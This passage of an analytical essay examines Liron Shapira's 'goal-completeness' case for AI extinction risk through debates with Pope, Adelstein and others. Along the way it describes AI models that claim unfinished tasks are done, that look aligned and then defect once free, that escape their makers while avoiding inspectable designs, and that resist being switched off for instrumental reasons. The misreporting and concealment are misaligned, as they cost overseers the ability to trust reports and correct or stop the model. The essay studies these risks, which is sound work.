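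These answers were not in any training data, because nobody knew them. In 2023, Pope told Shapira that he was greatly overestimating how far a system could reason beyond its training data. For mathematics, at least, Shapira's estimate now looks more accurate than Pope's.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer described one clue to how the model found its answers. His favorite trick is to replace a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that developed it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as problems can be. Pope could call this a recombination of patterns from the training data. But Sauer says that mathematicians themselves mostly work by applying a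 few tricks again and again. If reusing tricks counts as staying close to the data, then so does most human mathematics, and staying close to the data is less of a limit than Pope suggested.

Mathematicians can also make progress by thinking alone, which is not true of most goals. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Pope's essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, observed that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Another explained that a learner can improve by itself if it can tell its good work from its bad work more easily than it can produce good work. It makes many attempts, keeps the best and learns from them.

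Proofs meet this condition unusually well. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A plan to reduce a country's poverty can't be checked this way, and its effects may take ten years to appear.

Slow feedback also limits the value of intelligence. A third commenter imagined a person who needs a week to design an AI experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that needs an hour to design one with a 75% chance. If each experiment then runs for three weeks, the person gets a 50% chance every 28 days and the AI a 75% chance every 21 days. The AI plans far faster but is only about twice as productive. The strawberry test is probably limited in the same way, because cells take time to grow.

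### One procedure or many skills

AI's record is also very uneven. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open problems in mathematics, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Yet in Anthropic's comparison table, GPT-6 Astra scores only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work. One would not expect a general goal-to-action mapper to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades and then fail about four freelance jobs in five. Pope's theory explains this contrast better, because proofs are easy to check, unlike the quality of freelance work such as animation.

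Shapira can reasonably answer that a system may plan well even if it perceives poorly or uses tools badly. A freelance project may require an AI to inspect a video frame by frame or operate design software, and failing at either doesn't show that it planned poorly. Humans also have uneven abilities. Einstein might have been a terrible animator, but Shapira would still count him as goal-complete.

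Benchmark scores can't settle this, because a large enough collection of trained skills could earn the same scores as one general procedure. In a better experiment, researchers would remove a whole field, such as organic chemistry, from a model's training data, then give the model a textbook and a set of goals in that field. They would compare it with a model of the same size trained on the field in the usual way. If the first model soon caught up, that would be good evidence for a general ability to turn knowledge into plans. If it stayed far behind even with the textbook, Pope's view would look much stronger. The experiment would be expensive at the scale of the best current models, and it would be hard to remove every trace of chemistry from text about cooking, medicine and crime.

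## From goal-completeness to doom

An AI that can pursue any goal doesn't have to pursue a harmful one, so Shapira needs more than goal-completeness to reach human extinction. Pieced together from his post and his debates, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers build a powerful goal-complete AI, or goal-to-action mapper.
2. AI that comes near this design keeps moving toward it, because an agent with a goal gains by pursuing it better.
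3. The goal is a replaceable part, so the same machinery would serve a harmful goal just as well.
4. Someone installs a harmful goal, or the goal that developers intended fails to take hold.
5. The system acquires resources and removes obstacles, including people, because that helps with almost any goal.

Goal-completeness supplies steps 1 and 3, which describe general machinery with a slot for the goal. The other steps need separate support. When Pope wouldn't grant step 1, Shapira called it "a very load-bearing premise". He agreed that alignment, the job of making AI pursue what people intend, would seem much easier without that premise.

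### The pull toward goals

Shapira told Pope that goal-to-action mappers sit in a "basin of attraction", like the bottom of a bowl that a marble rolls into from any side. He said a training run might land near it, or one malevolent person in a basement might modify an open-source model. He thought the route mattered little, because once a system did some goal-to-action mapping, the temptation to do more would be strong. Pope didn't think this basin existed. He thought nobody would build a goal-to-action mapper by accident, and that a system that became one would gain little ability and might lose some.

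Shapira wrote up a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. In a comment under the write-up, he predicted that objections to the attractor would amount to "technically it doesn't have to be", and answered, "But realistically it will be lol."

A skeptic on LessWrong wanted more than that, and knew of no theorem showing that goal-directedness is an attractor. The reply was that an agent with a goal has an incentive to get better at pursuing it and to make everything else it controls serve the same goal. On this argument, many processes can produce such an agent, as evolution did, but once the most capable agent in the world is goal-directed, nothing will make it stop being so.

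It is easier to believe that an AI pursuing a goal single-mindedly would stay that way than that an AI would be drawn into that state in the first place. Beavers have had something like goals for millions of years without moving toward it, since a beaver can't rewrite its own brain. An AI would have to be able to rewrite itself, or have developers who do it. Developers do have a motive, because an agent that finishes more freelance projects earns more money. But customers also want an agent that stops when they tell it to, which gives developers a reason to avoid single-minded pursuit of a goal.

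The closest thing to a theorem here is a result about consistent preferences. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. It ends up with its original apple and three cents less. Under certain assumptions, an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it were maximizing some consistent measure of value. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this doesn't make the agent goal-directed in the worrying sense. Even a robot that only twitches meets the condition, since it can be described as valuing twitching above all else. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker claim that such arguments still imply a pressure toward goals, because an agent that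 keeps losing by its own standards has a reason to reform itself. Shapira can use that claim, but a pressure of unknown strength doesn't show that goal-directedness is inescapable.

### The engine and the steering wheel

Shapira's name for the dangerous part has changed. In August 2023, he recorded a debate with Alexander Campbell, the founder of a data company. Doom Debates released it in 2025 as *Gödel's Theorem Says Intelligence ≠ Power?*, with a chapter on "Goal-to-Action Mapping". The term "goal-completeness" first appeared in the December post, and it is also a chapter title in the Future of Life Institute's *Liron Shapira on Superintelligence Goals*. In a comment under *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, Shapira already wrote about a "goal engine + steering code" architecture, and by 2026 "goal engine" was his usual phrase in debates.

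The idea goes back to *Steering systems*, the 2023 post by Max H that helped inspire Shapira's own. It sketches a machine made of four parts. The action set lists what the machine can currently do, such as everything a person could do in a web browser. The world modeler takes a situation and an action, and predicts the next situation and the actions that will then be possible. The evaluation function gives any situation a score. The planner picks the few actions that look worth exploring, and chooses whether to carry each one out or only simulate it. A few lines of code connect the parts. They stop the search if the current situation scores high enough. Otherwise, they get promising actions from the planner, predict where each one leads, and repeat.

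Suppose the evaluation function gives higher scores to situations with fewer malaria cases. The world modeler predicts 100 cases in some district if the machine pays for bed nets, 200 if it does nothing, and 300 if it sabotages the supply of nets, so the machine pays for the nets. If someone then puts a minus sign in front of the score, the machine sabotages the supply instead, without any retraining or any change in its predictions or planning skill.

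Max H argues that each part could be safe and easy to inspect when used alone, while the assembled machine becomes dangerous as soon as someone plugs in a better planner or a worse evaluation function. Assembling the parts also takes little work. Hundreds of engineers worked on GPT-4, but a single developer can write the script that chains its answers together into an agent. A function that rewards a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles is probably simpler to write than one that captures human values.

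On a livestream of 22 May 2026, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira made the same point by comparing an AI to a car. The steering wheel is one component, and a powerful engine will drive the car wherever the wheels point. He argued that an AI whose steering is a separate module is therefore always close to going rogue.

The sketch assumes much of what critics dispute, because its planner accepts any evaluation function and serves them all equally well. A planner that learned from human text might not. Williawa, a caller on the livestream who uses Claude for AI research, was trying to build a training dataset for a deliberately misaligned AI. Claude objected that this was dangerous, so at least some of its values seem to affect how it plans. But it complied after repeated assurances that the cause was good, which makes the example less reassuring.

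A commenter under *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that for every goal, some possible AI would pursue it. The second, which is much stronger, is that a given AI's goals can be "cleanly factored apart" from its intelligence. Step 3 depends on the second claim. Shapira's definition doesn't establish it for real products, since an assistant that refuses some goals isn't goal-complete. He has to show that the assistant contains a goal-complete engine and that someone can extract it.

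He defended that picture in February 2026 against Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. The notes to the episode, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), compare goal engines to nuclear cores wrapped in friendly personalities. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, his review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Adelstein instead expects that an AI rewarded for behavior people like will become "a creature we like". On that view, there is no separate core beneath the personality. But the difference may not matter if somebody steals the system, because a thief with a complete copy could keep retraining it until it was no longer friendly.

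### Whether the intended goal takes hold

Pope's case for optimism rested largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Leading labs have since moved beyond this basic method, as a commenter points out under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to Adelstein. Adelstein uses "RLHF" loosely to mean current methods in general.

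In 2023, Pope thought such methods had basically solved alignment. He compared them to car suspensions. One from the 1960s would do badly in a modern sports car, but engineers know how to build suspensions and will keep improving them as cars get faster. Shapira answered that feedback works only while people can judge the AI's output. Anyone can mark down an answer that praises Hitler, he argued, but if a future AI presents a string of DNA for approval, people may test it, find nothing wrong and approve it, and two days later everyone dies.

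Another problem is inner alignment, which is whether a system adopts the goal its training was meant to teach or a different one that happened to earn the same rewards. A commenter on Adelstein's post cites a small neural network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the corner.

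Pope argued that even if AI reasons as generally as Shapira expects, what it uses its reasoning for would still depend on its training data, as it does for humans. An AI that generalizes better would pick up unexpected abilities, he said, but it would also generalize better from feedback about how to behave.

The human comparison can also be used against him. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution selected people for having children, but people invented contraception once they were clever enough. Adelstein thinks trainers can do better than evolution by rewarding and punishing an AI in more and more kinds of situation, the way one trains a rat with food and shocks. He gives about a 70% chance that roughly today's methods would avoid a catastrophe. Shapira, however, compared AI to a student who gets an A by spotting the answers in a reflection, and whose teacher concludes that the student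 knows the subject. He made the comparison at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, in June 2026. Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, expects AI to look aligned in this way and then do something else once it is free. His opponent in that exchange, Ishan, replied that a network starts out blank, with no hidden wish to kill anyone that training could cover up.

Today's AI does sometimes cheat. Williawa told Shapira that Claude will report that it has solved a task when it hasn't, and called this a sign of misalignment. Ishan saw nothing hidden in such behavior, and argued that developers set out to make Claude a good coder and accidentally trained it to lie about its code. That explanation gives some hope, because developers can correct a training mistake once they find it. But it still describes an intended goal that training failed to instill, which is step 4, and such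 mistakes will be harder to find once AI does work that people can't check.

An AI could also do harm without any such mistake in its goal. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a computer and tell it that this is a simulation, but they have accidentally connected the model to the internet. The model ignores the signs that its target is real and breaks in.

This imaginary case fits the goal engine better than Claude's false reports do. People supply a goal, the system pursues it competently, and the restraint that should stop it is too weak. But the model has no harmful goal of its own, let alone a plan to seize power to protect one. A chip that can run any program can run a virus, but most chips mostly run ordinary software. To get from "can pursue any goal" to "will pursue a catastrophic one", Shapira needs evidence about which goals people and training will install, and goal-completeness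 doesn't provide it.

### If someone asks for the wrong thing

Williawa's main complaint on the livestream was that the goal engine argument is about misuse. Yudkowsky argues instead that developers will fail at inner alignment. If they succeed, Williawa said, the first superintelligence will be on their side, and they will use it to stop terrorists from building or repurposing another.

The steering-systems post had convinced Shapira when he first read it, but he accepted that the goal engine persuades hardly anyone else, as several people had told him. He also allowed that a company which solved alignment and won the race could conceivably create a kind of heaven. But he worried about other people with superintelligent AI. Sooner or later, someone would type in a wish to be emperor, or to give the Earth back to the animals. If one company could prevent this, it would rule the world, which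 he didn't consider a very good outcome either.

His more general answer was that the case for doom is "disjoint". He sees many separate ways to fail, so he prefers to look for flaws in each hopeful scenario rather than defend a single path to disaster. For example, he said an aligned AI might build a more powerful AI and pass on its values imperfectly, and the errors could then compound. Williawa thought a properly aligned superintelligence would recognize that danger. Williawa put the probability of doom at about 50%, but attributed nearly all of it to failed inner alignment.

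*Steering systems* gives a stronger version of Shapira's answer. Misuse is most dangerous if inner alignment turns out to be easy, because a would-be emperor needs an AI that faithfully adopts the goal it receives. If inner alignment turns out to be hard, nobody can rely on the AI at all. The goal-engine argument therefore covers the futures that Yudkowsky's argument leaves out. If alignment fails in 30% of futures and failure is always fatal, Shapira needs doom in about 29% of the remaining futures to reach his overall figure of 50%, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 is roughly 0.5. That is a high rate for misuse and successors to produce if the first aligned system can do what Williawa expects. Whether it can depends on how far ahead it is. Its makers might well be able to stop everyone else with a lead of several years, but probably not with a lead of three weeks.

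### Resources and obstacles

The last step rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that the same few means are useful for almost any end. An AI whose goal is to prove a theorem and one whose goal is to make paperclips can both use more computers, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. In the comments on his 2023 post, Shapira wrote that in most scenarios with goal-complete AI, humans lose power. After that, he wrote, either one AI improves itself explosively or a small number agree to split up the universe.

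Adelstein asks why an AI would pursue its goal without limit. An AI that has to book a flight is finished once it has the ticket. Max H's sketch stops searching when a situation scores above a set target, so a goal engine doesn't have to pursue ever more of anything. The usual reply is that even a modest goal gives an agent some reason to keep going, since extra resources protect it against surprises. That reply works for an agent designed to be as certain of success as possible, but not for one that stops once it has a 95% chance. Goal-completeness implies that developers could ask for the second kind too.

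Campbell denied that superhuman intelligence would bring vast power, and appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, if a consistent system of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a program could list its axioms, then the system can neither prove nor refute some statements. Human mathematicians face the same limit, and it hasn't stopped people from designing weapons. Adelstein's example is more relevant. John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, couldn't have taken over the world, especially as a disembodied mind communicating through a computer. Adelstein still thinks there is an 80% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would be able to kill everyone.

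His 2.6% comes from multiplying that figure by several others. He gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, a 30% chance that it is misaligned by default, and a 30% chance that nobody then finds a fix. He also thinks a frightening near miss might well lead to a ban in time. He calls that roughly a coin flip, but his total implies a 40% chance that no ban comes:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

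Shapira objected that this is the multiple-stage fallacy, in which one makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Adelstein does say that each estimate assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. Even so, a 70% chance of finding a fix looks too high if today's methods have already proved inadequate. Lowering it to 40% doubles the total to about 5%.

That is still far from Shapira's 50%, but 2.6% is the wrong number to compare with his because it covers only misaligned AI. Adelstein puts the chance that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. If Williawa is right that the goal engine concerns misuse, it is relevant mainly to the 8%.

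### Three claims at LessOnline

At LessOnline, Shapira defended three claims against challengers from the audience: that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first ones, and that even with aligned superintelligence the equilibrium is lethal. The debate over the first claim was mostly about electricity and dates, with "soon" taken to mean as late as 2036 or even 2050. Goal-completeness matters in that debate only as a description of the superintelligence he expects.

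Goal-completeness mattered more in the argument over alignment. A challenger named Peter thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to value life, whatever its programming. Shapira replied that someone could still tell such an AI to compare the world with one in which all humans are dead, and to find a way to get from the first to the second. This is the same idea as Max H's evaluation function. It shows that a murderous superintelligence is possible, but the claim under debate was that the first superintelligences will be misaligned, which Peter could still doubt.

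Another challenger, Slava, expected future AI to resemble a company, with many agents passing messages that people and weaker AI can read. Shapira agreed that such a modular system would be easier to inspect, but he feared a superintelligent virus that escapes its makers, as computer viruses have done, and avoids a transparent design because transparency would get it caught. Such a virus would already have a goal to protect, whereas the goal engine in *Steering systems* is dangerous because anyone can swap out one of its modules.

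Goal-completeness fits best with the claim about a lethal equilibrium. Aligning one AI doesn't change the goals people give another, and if the engine is general, every new copy gives someone another chance to choose a bad goal. This would end in extinction only if the defenders' AI failed to contain the others, but a goal-complete AI could be given that goal too.
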